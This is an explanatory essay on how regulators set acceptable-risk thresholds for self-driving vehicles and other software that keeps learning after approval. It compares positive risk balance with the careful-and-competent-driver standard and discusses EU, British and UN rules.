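# Acceptable-risk thresholds for systems that keep learning after approval

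## What a risk threshold is, and what changes when a system keeps learning

A risk threshold is the level of risk above which a regulator will not accept a system. Regulators set thresholds for aircraft, railways and drugs, and they now need them for software that drives cars or reads medical scans. Most of the available tests come from those older fields and assume that the public will use the same system the regulator examined. That assumption used to be fairly harmless, but it fails when software keeps learning after approval. A regulator approves one version, and some months later people are riding in cars driven by a later one or receiving diagnoses from it.

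Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes a safety record covering more than 270 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026. By August, as ChinaTechNews reported in *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026), passengers in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco could be riding in a new vehicle with the company's sixth-generation driving system, while the older Jaguars remained in service in the same cities. Most of the record presumably comes from the older cars, so it is not obvious how much of it counts as evidence about the new ones.

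The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank with 69 member countries, argues in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that if a car's code substantially rewrites itself after certification, the car is no longer the machine that was certified. Approvals of single components lapse in the same way. A regulator may have examined automatic braking together with one hazard detector, but if the detector then changes, nobody has examined the new combination.

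### The parts of a threshold

A testable risk threshold has five parts: a harm, a unit of exposure, a rate, a baseline and a degree of confidence. For a car, the harm might be a death and the unit an hour of driving. For a diagnostic program, they might be a missed cancer and a patient screened. The rate is how many of these harms the regulator will tolerate per unit. The baseline is the level of risk the regulator compares the system with, usually that of human performance. The degree of confidence is how sure the regulator wants to be that the true rate is below the limit.

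Setting a risk threshold involves several choices. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guide to the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, allows manufacturers to count deaths, injuries or collisions, or to measure the energy of impact. They can count deaths per hour, per kilometre or per trip. They also choose which human-driven service to compare the system with: taxis for a robotaxi, or trucks for a driverless truck running between depots. These choices determine the acceptance criterion, the stated condition that the system must meet.

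The unit matters more than it seems to. Take a limit of 1 death per 10 million hours of driving, the figure that the EU rules offer as an example. At an average of 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 500 million kilometres in 10 million hours. One death per 500 million kilometres is 2 deaths per billion kilometres. At 100 km/h the same hourly limit works out at 1 death per billion kilometres, and at 20 km/h it is 5, so a single number by the hour is a lenient standard by distance for slow vehicles and a strict one for fast ones. It can even reverse a ranking, as with these two invented systems:

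| System | Average speed | Deaths per 10 million hours | Deaths per billion km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town shuttle | 20 km/h | 1 | 5 |
| Motorway car | 100 km/h | 2 | 2 |

The shuttle is twice as safe as the car per hour of operation, but less than half as safe per kilometre. Both columns are correct, and they suit different purposes. A passenger travelling between towns has reason to measure risk by distance, while an engineer comparing the car with other machinery whose use is measured in hours will want the hourly figure.

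Changing the severity of harm being counted has a similar effect. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, but 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off. Waymo does better than human drivers on both measures, though by different margins. In other cases, which of two systems ranks as safer could depend on which harms the regulator counts. A very cautious car that brakes hard at shadows might kill fewer people but have more minor rear-end collisions, and a diagnostic program might miss fewer cancers but send more healthy patients for biopsies.

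Whether a system meets a threshold based on human driving also depends on the baseline chosen. The Forum cites average rates of one death per 74 million miles driven in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom, or about 8.4 and 3.2 deaths per billion kilometres. A system that caused 5 deaths per billion kilometres would be safer than the American average but less safe than the British one. National averages also include old and new cars, motorways and village streets, and sober and drunk drivers, whereas a robotaxi fleet is usually new, uniform and confined to a few cities.

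Confidence is the part people most often leave out, perhaps because the percentages look firm. Waymo's 95% reduction corresponds to 55 fewer serious crashes, which implies that about three happened where the human benchmark predicted 58. Two more would have lowered the reduction to 91%. There is even less data on deaths. A fleet whose true rate was exactly 2 deaths per billion kilometres would expect slightly under one death in 270 million miles, so a fleet could easily drive that far without a death whether its true rate was above or below the limit.

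### One person's risk and everyone's

A rate per hour describes the risk of one more hour of driving, so the number of deaths also depends on how many hours are driven. Suppose again a rate of 1 death per 10 million hours. Someone who spends 300 hours a year in such cars has a yearly risk of death of at most 3 in 100,000, and less if some of the dead are pedestrians or people in other vehicles. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driven ten hours a day, would cause about 1.5 deaths a year. A fleet of 20,000 would cause about 7.

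*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) gives those fleet sizes for Waymo now and at the end of 2027, but the death rate here is only an illustration, not the company's own. No passenger in the larger fleet faces a higher risk per ride, and total road deaths may well fall if the cars replace worse human drivers. But at an unchanged rate, the deaths that the public can trace to the machine rise fivefold, and a regulator who limits only the rate does not limit that number.

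The EU has also limited vehicle numbers, though for a different purpose. Its small-series scheme exempts driverless vehicles from certain other vehicle rules if no more than 1,500 of a type are registered each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the cap for automated parking but kept it for other uses. Such a cap also limits the total harm one type can do while regulators are still unsure how often it causes harm.

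An average can also hide a high risk to a few people. Simon Burton, a safety engineer at Bosch writing in the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020), describes a car that is unusually likely to misclassify highway construction workers. Most kilometres of highway have no construction workers, so the error barely changes the overall rate, but Burton doubts that courts or the public would tolerate it. A software update could introduce an error like this, or move risk from passengers to cyclists, without visibly changing the average.

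Updates also change how harm is spread over time. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently of one another, but cars that share software can all acquire the same fault on the same day. The Forum warns that an update or a change in the driving environment may produce clusters of crashes that a model of random, independent failures would not predict.

### What exactly the regulator approves

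In the EU and many other places, a new vehicle design needs type approval, which is official certification that it meets the rules, before it can be sold. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) treats vehicles as one type with regard to their automated driving system (the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task) if they do not differ in essentials such as the system's characteristics and design. Approval therefore applies to a design, so it matters how much new software can change before the design counts as a different one.

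Approval also covers only a given operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system may work. A car approved for dry motorways in daylight is not approved for a snowy village at night. Extending the domain changes the risk even if the code stays the same, because the maker demonstrated the rate only for the original domain.

Much of the evidence now comes as a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), and these rules rely on safety cases. The manufacturer must argue that the system poses no unreasonable risk and that it drives at least as well as a competent human (UN News,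 *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The law firm Sidley found no quantitative performance requirement in the draft rules (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The UN rules therefore supply only one of the five parts of a threshold, the baseline, and leave the manufacturer to argue for the rest.

The drafts also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report on them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and this monitoring than on the older pass/fail tests. Monitoring can at least follow later versions of a system, which a pass/fail test of one version does not cover.

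### Four kinds of change after approval

"It keeps learning" covers several situations, and they trouble a threshold in different ways.

In the simplest case, the software is frozen, meaning that its behaviour stays the same until its maker releases a new version. Every hour it runs adds evidence about the same system, as the usual thresholds assume. Frozen versions are in everyday commercial use, though each version of a robotaxi's software is likely to be followed by another.

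In 2026, commercial robotaxi makers normally update their software in periodic releases. The maker collects data from the fleet, retrains parts of the software, tests the result and sends it out. Each version stays fixed after release, and sometimes two or more are on the road at once, as with Waymo's old and new cars. Each version can have its own tests and approval. But evidence about rare harms builds up slowly, and the next version may arrive before there is much evidence about the current one.

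A system that learns continuously changes its own behaviour while in service, so there are no releases to approve. If the learning is shared across a fleet, whatever one car learns on Monday, including a mistake, may change how every car drives by Tuesday. If each device learns separately, two cars that left the factory identical come to behave differently, until there is no common version whose failure rate anyone could measure. Both forms are common where errors do little harm. Advertising systems retrain on the clicks of all their users, and phone keyboards adapt to their owners. Approved cars and diagnostic programs that do the same are much harder to find.

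Regulators and trade bodies have mostly tried to restrain continued learning in advance. The motoring federation FIA (2021) said that vehicle rules should not allow self-learning in operation. At a UN meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' organisation OICA supported requiring approval for each new version of AI software relevant to type approval. EU law is more ambiguous. As Ciuffo and colleagues set out, a manufacturer must describe its data processing "if continuous learning algorithms are implemented", which suggests that the drafters did not mean to forbid such algorithms. But the manufacturer must also change a unit's identification whenever new software alters its function for the purposes of the regulation, so on a plain reading, a car that altered its driving every day would need a new identifier every day.

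In the fourth situation, the software learns nothing and stays the same, but its surroundings change. A city fills with electric scooters, for example, or a hospital buys a scanner whose images differ slightly from those the program was trained on. This can happen to any product in use. A failure rate depends on both the system and its setting, so it can double without any change to the code, and a rule that requires re-approval only when the software changes will not apply. The EU rules do require manufacturers to manage safety over the system's lifetime, with new traffic scenarios and worn sensors listed as examples.

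The term "post-approval learning" covers the two middle cases, which are released updates trained on new data and continuous learning. The fourth case also matters because the same monitoring has to detect it.

### Where the views divide

Supporters of positive risk balance would accept a system once it causes less total harm than the human activity it replaces. Others prefer to compare the system with a careful and competent driver, the legal model of a good, unimpaired driver. Under ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", a maker must keep reducing risk until further reductions would take expense and effort grossly disproportionate to their benefit. Advocates of a fixed maximum failure rate would hold every system to a limit set in advance.

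Some people want regulators to approve each new version of a system. Others want regulators to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests each must pass. Another view is that the threshold should be stricter for machines because the public demands it.

These positions differ partly over values. People disagree about whether a lower total is enough if one group bears more of the risk, whether the duty to reduce harm stops once the machine outperforms a person, and whether public dislike of machine error deserves any weight in the rule. Other disputes are about facts that evidence could settle, at least in principle. They concern whether anyone can demonstrate a rate of a few deaths per billion kilometres before the next version replaces the one under test, whether updates make approved systems safer in practice, and whether people judge a machine's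 error more harshly than a person's. The parties also disagree about whether an approval should apply to a version, a planned series of versions, or the manufacturer's way of producing them.

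## No more harm than human driving: positive risk balance

When a regulator refuses to approve a driverless car, most of the people who would have ridden in it travel anyway, many of them in cars driven by humans, and some of those cars crash. Supporters of positive risk balance therefore require only that a driverless car do less harm than the human drivers it replaces.

In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer and one of the test's main critics, puts road deaths in the United States at about 40,000 a year. If machines took over all the driving and killed 20% fewer people per kilometre, about 8,000 fewer people would die each year. A regulator who waited for a machine twice as good would let those deaths continue in the meantime. By the same reasoning, a machine that does slightly more harm than people fails the test, however convenient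 or promising it is.

### The German rule and the EU test

The term "positive risk balance" comes from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). The transport minister appointed its members, who included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives of Daimler and Volkswagen, under the former constitutional judge Udo di Fabio. The commission wrote that licensing automated systems is unjustifiable unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". If the balance is positive, the commission held, the risks that engineers cannot remove are no reason to keep the technology off the road.

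The commission added that introducing such systems "may be socially and ethically mandated" where they could limit harm. iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, summarised this as an ethical imperative, which is stronger than the commission's wording. In the same rule, the commission wrote that a legal duty to use fully automated transport is ethically questionable. It also did not say how much safer than people a machine must be before society will accept it.

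The European Commission's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles include a similar test. They define unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk, to occupants and other road users, than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. Under point 3.5.5.4.1 of Annex III, Part 2, a manufacturer must show that the system's entry into service will not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

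A system exactly as dangerous as human driving would pass the EU test and fail the German one. The EU test is stricter in another respect, since a car that halved motorway deaths but handled pedestrian crossings worse than people do would fail it. The European Commission kept this wording when it amended the rules in March 2026, but it added a requirement for automated parking that does not depend on human performance. At speeds of up to 30 km/h, the car must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its path.

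### Building the human baseline

Both tests need a figure for human driving, and the analyst has to construct it, starting with which drivers to count. A robotaxi could be compared with all drivers or with the ride-hail drivers it competes against. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites a crash benchmark for ride-hail drivers that Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, published in 2023.

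Leaving out drunk and distracted drivers lowers the baseline death rate considerably. Suppose that people in some region drive 100 billion kilometres a year and 1,000 people die, a rate of 10 deaths per billion kilometres, and that drunk or badly distracted drivers cover 5 billion of those kilometres and cause 350 of the deaths. The other drivers cause 650 deaths over 95 billion kilometres, or about 6.8 per billion. A machine with a rate of 8 would have a death rate 20% lower than that of all drivers together, but 17% higher than that of the sober, attentive ones.

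Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, treat the exclusion of drunk drivers from the human baseline as a policy choice. If the aim is to reduce deaths, the machine should be compared with the drivers it actually replaces. A robotaxi outside a bar at closing time may replace a drunk driver, while a driverless bus replaces a sober professional. But no regulator would license a drunk driver, so it seems odd to give a machine credit for beating one. People persuaded by this second argument often prefer a behavioural standard, that of the careful and competent driver, to any crash average.

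A fleet should be compared with human drivers on the same mix of roads. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the most dangerous class of road has about five times the death rate per mile of the safest, the turnpike. Suppose people have 2 deaths per billion kilometres on the turnpike and 10 on the dangerous roads, and drive equally far on both, for an average of 6. A fleet that drives exactly as well as people on every road, but covers 90% of its distance on the turnpike, will have a rate of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. That looks 53% safer than the human average. Weighting the human rates by the fleet's mix of roads also gives 2.8, so the apparent gain disappears.

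The analyst then has to repeat this for darkness, weather and traffic, and may run out of human data, because working out how far people drove in the rain at dusk takes detailed records. Matching can also be too strict. A system that never exceeds 130 km/h prevents the crashes that people have at 180 km/h, but an analyst who counted only human crashes below 130 km/h would miss that benefit.

Comparisons with human driving should also match the vehicles. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with a death rate 10% below the human average, with the whole reduction due to automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. These cars are more dangerous with the computer driving than with a human driving, but the better brakes hide the added risk. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. As some evidence for it, they cite an analysis by the transport researcher Noah Goodall in which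 early users of a driver-assistance feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off. That feature needed a supervising human, so the result is weak evidence about robotaxis. Still, it seems right that if buyers could have the brakes without the automation, the automated car should be compared with a human-driven car that has them too.

Unreported crashes distort the comparison in the other direction. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) lists under-reporting and inconsistent crash definitions among the weaknesses of most human benchmarks. People often settle a scraped bumper without calling the police, while American operators of driverless cars must report crashes far too small to involve the police. One remedy is to scale up the human count. If police hear of 40 in every 100 minor crashes, the analyst divides the police figure by 0.4.

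The other remedy is to count only the automated vehicles' crashes that would have reached the police anyway. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) did this with 828 American incidents from 2021 to 2024. Between 103 and 295 of them counted, depending on the definition. One definition included any crash after which a vehicle needed towing. But operators also tow robotaxis that cannot resume driving by themselves, whether or not they are damaged. Under that definition, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share of automated vehicles' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes were left.

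Jang also found that about half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty. This explained about 42% of the apparent gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injured someone. An empty car means fewer injuries, but this isn't evidence of better driving, and a human driver might never have made the trip.

Finally, the analyst has to add deaths to injuries. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, assume that each step up in severity is ten times worse than the last, and note that no standard method exists. The weights can decide the outcome, as in this invented case:

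| | Fatal crashes | Severe-injury crashes | Slight-injury crashes | Total if a fatal crash counts 100 | Total if a fatal crash counts 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Machine | 12 | 60 | 800 | 2,600 | 7,400 |

For both the machine and human drivers, a slight-injury crash counts as 1 and a severe one as 10. The machine does 13% less harm than human drivers if a fatal crash counts as 100, but 6% more if it counts as 500. There are reasonable arguments for either weight, so the regulator has good reason to choose one before anyone has seen the results.

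### When harm moves from one group to another

Koopman and Widen's main objection would stand even if everyone agreed on the arithmetic. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians a year, and automated vehicles driving the same distance would kill 40 of each.

| | Human driving | Machines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants | 70 | 40 | −43% |
| Pedestrians | 30 | 40 | +33% |
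| Everyone | 100 | 80 | −20% |

The total falls by a fifth, so the automated vehicles pass. But pedestrians, who don't benefit from the rides, now face a third more risk. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's larger example, in which an automated vehicle saves 1,000 occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians, a net gain of 900 lives that may still be unacceptable. Koopman has since proposed a more extreme example, in which road deaths in America fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He does not expect this to happen, but uses it to argue that hardly anyone judges safety by the total alone.

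This objection contains two claims. Koopman and Widen mostly present it as a forecast that the public will reject such an outcome, which should be judged by evidence about public attitudes. The thought experiments give more support to a claim about fairness, which could be correct even if the public never noticed the shift.

Those who judge the machines by total harm can answer that most pedestrians are also passengers. If everyone walked and rode in the same proportions, each person's risk would fall by 20%, and everyone would have reason to accept the machines in advance. The German ethics commission reasoned similarly about programming cars to minimise casualties in a crash, which it compared to compulsory vaccination, but on the condition that the programming reduce every road user's risk equally. Someone who walks everywhere and never takes a robotaxi faces a third more risk without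 any benefit. If the commission's condition applies to licensing as well as to crash programming, the machines in the table don't meet it.

The more common reply is to keep the test and apply it to each group separately. According to Koopman and Widen, an EU expert group recommended in 2020 that no category of road user should face more harm, even if the total falls. The EU's scenario-by-scenario test partly achieves this, since many dangers to pedestrians belong to recognisable scenarios. But it would not detect a car that, in an emergency swerve, protected its occupants at the expense of people on the pavement while the total harm in that scenario stayed the same.

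Junietz and colleagues set separate limits for users and passers-by. They allow users more risk because users choose the car and benefit from it. For passers-by, they cap the new risk from automation at 2.5 deaths per ten million people a year. Passers-by meet more of the cars as the fleet grows, so the permitted death rate per vehicle has to fall.

In the example, a regulator who insisted on group balances would turn away machines that save 20 lives a year. Supporters of group balances can accept that openly, or they can argue that the alternative is a better version a few months later. The second answer is often believable when the maker can update the software. In that case, a six-month delay would mean about 10 more deaths, and pedestrians would be no worse off at the end of it.

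Chance can also make a group appear to have been harmed, and this becomes more likely as the number of groups grows. If the true expectation is 30 pedestrian deaths a year, chance alone will produce 40 or more in about one year in twenty. Across ten independent groups of that size, the probability that at least one will show such a rise by chance in a given year is more than one in three. Anyone who divides the population finely enough can find a group that did badly. A workable rule would have to name its groups beforehand and allow for some random variation. Koopman's later wording, "no substantive increase" in risk to an identifiable group, leaves room for such variation.

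The evidence on how driverless cars' crashes are distributed is partial but mildly reassuring. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. Some other types must therefore make up a larger share, but they may still happen less often per mile. Jang cites a 68% lower rate of police-reportable crashes for Waymo, and at that rate a crash type would have to more than triple its share before it happened more often per mile than with human drivers. These figures cannot rule out a shift in deaths, which are far rarer, or a danger to some smaller group such as road workers.

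### Striking the balance again after each update

The EU's overall target refers to the system's "entry into service", which a manufacturer could read as a single event. The manufacturer also has continuing duties. It must monitor crashes, have processes to correct safety gaps after registration, and renew the certificate for its safety management system at least every three years. These duties keep the manufacturer under review, but they do not clearly oblige it to reassess the risk balance for each release.

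Showing a positive risk balance once provides little evidence about later versions. As Koopman notes, every software update can weaken predictions based on past data. Repeating the comparison with human drivers for each version would help, but safety could still decline between versions. Suppose human drivers cause 10 deaths per billion kilometres, the first version of a system causes 5, and an update causes 9. The update passes, although its death rate is 80% higher than the first version's. To prevent this, the regulator would also have to compare each version with its predecessor. The ethics commission's rules offer some support for this, since they oblige manufacturers to keep optimising their systems and, where possible and reasonable, to improve those already delivered.

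Pooling mileage across software versions can hide a bad update altogether. If the old version covered 90% of the fleet's distance at half the human death rate, and the new one has covered 10% at one and a half times that rate, the combined record is still 40% better than human driving, even though the cars now on the road are 50% worse. Regulators who check the risk balance for each group also need to redo it after each update, with even less data for each group.

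The ethics commission did not think a positive risk balance was enough for continuous learning. It wanted self-learning systems kept away from safety-critical functions until there is sufficient certainty that they assess situations correctly and meet safety requirements. Until then, they might adapt the car's controls to the driver's habits, for instance. A regulator could still compute a rolling balance for a fleet of self-learning cars by comparing the past year's harm with that of human driving. This would show how the fleet had behaved over a year in which the software might have changed many times. It is useful for deciding when to intervene, but a weak basis for approving whatever the cars will do next.

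The risk of human driving can also change. Junietz and colleagues tie their limit to the decline in deaths on German motorways, though they note that the decline had slowed. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports no improvement in the United States, where the fatal rate has stayed between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles (roughly 7 to 9 per billion kilometres) since 2014.

Where human driving does improve, a fixed baseline becomes lenient. If the human rate starts at 8.4 deaths per billion kilometres and falls by 3% a year as cars with better brakes replace old ones, a machine that stays at 7 is safer than people at approval but has lost its advantage after six years. Manufacturers can fairly complain that a moving target makes planning harder. But the case for positive risk balance rests on what would happen without the machine, so the baseline in year seven should be how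 safely people drive that year.

A moving baseline also becomes harder to interpret if automated vehicles succeed. Human crash rates will then depend partly on how well those vehicles avoid other people's mistakes, and the people who still drive may be an unusual group. Junietz and colleagues point out that once the technology is in use, nobody can check how crash numbers would have developed without it. If people stopped driving altogether, the regulator would have to project the old trend in human crash rates forward or compare automated vehicles with one another.

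Some would allow a machine to do worse than people at first if it will do better later. Junietz and colleagues build this into their limit for society as a whole:

limit = h + s × (1 − m)/m − 3s

Here h is the human rate of fatal crashes on its current trend, s is the usual yearly scatter around that trend, and m is the machines' share of traffic. At the start, the total may exceed the trend by one s, an amount that could pass for ordinary variation. Once machines do all the driving, their rate must be three s below it. Their figures for German motorways imply an h of about 1.5 fatal crashes per billion kilometres and an s of about 0.09. If h stays constant, the limits come out as follows:

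| Machines' share of traffic | Permitted fatal crashes per billion km |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10.5 |
| 10% | 2.1 |
| 25% | 1.5 |
| 100% | 1.2 |

Self-driving vehicles would not have to be as safe as human drivers until they made up a quarter of traffic. The initial limit is so high only because a few such vehicles can hardly affect the national total. In practice, a separate limit for users would apply long before they reached that share, but at 2.15 it is still about 40% above the human rate.

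The same paper cites aviation in support. According to Airbus data, each new generation of airliner began with a higher rate of fatal accidents than the aircraft already flying, and within five to ten years had the lowest rate. The early rates are based on few flights, and the aircraft had human crews, but the history suggests that a high initial accident rate need not last. It does not settle whether the early passengers should have borne the extra risk.

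Koopman and Widen describe early losses of this kind as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones, and ask how heavily to discount gains that may never arrive. Suppose a system causes 10 extra deaths a year for three years and then prevents 20 a year. It breaks even halfway through the fifth year, though the people who died early do not benefit. If the later gains have only an even chance of arriving, the expected break-even point moves to the end of the sixth year.

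Early release does not have to mean accepting extra deaths now for the sake of later safety. In a well-known RAND model, self-driving cars are already 10% safer than human drivers when they are released, so deaths do not rise at first. And where Waymo already reports fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a regulator has little reason to accept extra deaths. The argument for accepting them is stronger for conditions such as heavy snow, if the cars can learn to handle those conditions only by driving in them.

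## As good as a careful and competent driver

A driving examiner decides whether a learner may drive alone by watching them drive, without estimating how many crashes they will cause. Supporters of the careful and competent driver standard would approve automated vehicles in much the same way. The regulator would describe good driving and check whether the system drives like that, so the description need not include a rate of harm.

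The standard is stricter than the human average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, and it fits how people already treat bad driving. *Automated Vehicles* (2020), a consultation paper by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, the two bodies that advise on law reform in Great Britain, reports that 3,214 people were imprisoned in England and Wales over ten years for causing death or serious injury by driving. The commissions' final report of January 2022 points out that a machine held only to the human average could sometimes crash as a drunk driver does. Courts send people to prison for such crashes, but the regulator would have to treat them as acceptable.

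### Three options for Great Britain

The Law Commissions asked the public to choose between three standards, which they later listed in descending order of safety:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, meaning one for which a court would hold the driver liable in negligence;
- overall, safer than the average human driver.

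No option won a majority. Of 89 respondents, 24 preferred the average driver, 22 the competent and careful driver and 5 the fault test, according to the final report. The other 38 suggested variations or something else.

Some engineers liked the fault test because they could turn it into formulas. Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, proposed five rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind, and converted them into safe speeds and distances. A car that kept to the formulas would by definition never be responsible for a crash.

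Courts expect more of human drivers. The Law Commissions describe a Scottish case in which a 13-year-old girl stepped out from behind a school minibus and a car hit her. The driver was doing 50 mph on a road with a 60 mph limit, but was still liable for not slowing down for the bus and not keeping a proper lookout. A formula that didn't account for school buses might have cleared him.

The commissions concluded that the choice was political and that ministers should make it. They recommended a law requiring the transport secretary to publish a standard against which automated driving "can be measured", including a comparison with the harm that human drivers cause in Great Britain.

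### The Act and the ten draft principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them.

The government expects roads to become safer if driverless vehicles drive as well as careful people, but that may not happen. Driverless buses might not make the roads safer if the professional drivers they replaced were just as careful. Cheap robotaxis could add so much traffic that crashes rose even though each car drove well.

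The draft statement appeared in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a public consultation. It sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The transport secretary must have particular regard to ten principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. In shortened form, self-driving vehicles should:

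1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone in Great Britain;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design;
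10. suit the territory where they operate.

Most of these describe behaviour that an examiner could look for, but nobody in the passenger seat could judge the sixth, which is whether a car improves road safety for everyone. Under it, makers should avoid any "disproportionate increase" in risk to a group of road users. That is looser than forbidding any increase, and the draft does not define "disproportionate".

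Under the tenth principle, data on human drivers used for comparison should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A maker therefore cannot pass by comparing its cars with drunk drivers or with drivers in a country where the roads are more dangerous.

None of the ten principles mentions learning. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had said that automated vehicles, unlike human drivers, could learn continuously across a fleet. The Department for Transport left software updates and lessons from incidents to other parts of the regulatory system, such as the conditions attached to each authorisation.

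The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government does not appear to have announced a decision. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the transport technology association ITS UK supported the draft, calling it "a strong and sensible foundation". It had earlier told the Law Commissions that the fault test was the most practical of their three options.

### Why the government declined to set a number

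Some people had asked for a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or being as safe as the safest few per cent of them. The Department for Transport declined, for three main reasons.

One problem was a lack of mileage. No company yet runs self-driving vehicles at scale in Great Britain, and the department does not expect trials and small pilots to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Suppose a pilot has 100 cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year, or 5 million miles a year between them. At the British average of one death per 192 million miles, human drivers covering that distance each year would cause about one death every 38 years. Injuries and minor collisions are more common, but even these would be few in a small pilot.

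Another reason was that the human baseline is hard to measure. Risk varies by type of road, and a pilot may cover only part of one city, where good local figures are scarce. Official statistics also miss some collisions, and problems at some police forces have made certain regional records unreliable. The department thinks this hardly affects the national trend, but it does affect local comparisons.

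The department's remaining reason was that crash figures are available only after the cars are on the road, so the transport secretary could not know at authorisation whether a vehicle had met the target.

That is a good reason not to use a crash rate as the test for authorisation, but a weaker one for having no number at all. The transport secretary must report every year on whether the fleet is meeting the Act's two aims, and will need to compare crashes in some way to do so. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart had already written that a standard would be hard to measure before deployment and would have its main effect afterwards, when a regulator could use it to reassure the public or take vehicles off the road. The government could have kept behavioural tests for authorisation and set a number for the annual review. Without one, it is unclear how bad a year's figures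 would have to be before anyone acted.

### Too low, too vague or too high

Many critics think the standard is too low. In the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a separate summary of 80 responses to the call for evidence, several respondents argued that the public expects far more of automated vehicles than of human drivers, and compared the vehicles with trains and aircraft. Transport for London had told the Law Commissions that it wanted automated vehicles to be safer than a competent and careful driver and to keep improving. Thatcham Research, which tests cars for insurers, suggested comparing an automated vehicle with a competent driver whose car has the best driver assistance on sale.

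The argument that this standard is too low has some merit. A machine that has sensors on every side and never gets tired can avoid some crashes that no careful person could. If the law requires only human-level performance, a manufacturer has no duty under this standard to use the machine's abilities beyond that level.

The Department for Transport replied that nobody had defined a standard higher than careful and competent. When people suggested behaviours for a higher standard, they often repeated those they had already listed for the ordinary one. The department also feared that adding British requirements to the international rules would delay the cars and their safety benefits.

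The chosen standard is also vague, and the call for evidence produced no clear definition of it. People in government workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, although they could readily describe the behaviour it covers. The International Underwriting Association, which represents insurers, had earlier asked for a "clear and quantifiable" definition, perhaps based on the frequency and severity of incidents. Without one, two examiners could see a car pause at a junction and disagree about whether the pause was careful or incompetent.

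A less common complaint is that the standard is too high. As the researcher Bryan Reimer told the Law Commissions, "humans and robots will make different mistakes". A machine might be far better than people at keeping its distance but slightly worse at recognising a pedestrian half hidden by a van. If it had to match a good driver in every situation, the regulator could keep it off the road even though it would reduce deaths overall. This is also the argument for positive risk balance. In 2020 the commissions themselves preferred a blend, with the careful driver as the aspiration in each scenario and some tolerance for rare failures in which the vehicle was not at fault.

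### The United Nations clause

The same standard appears in two new international texts. UN Regulation 185 would govern approvals under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 has parallel requirements for countries outside that treaty, such as the United States. According to the Department for Transport, Regulation 185 requires automated driving systems, "as a general concept", to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) gives a similar clause from the draft of Global Technical Regulation 26.

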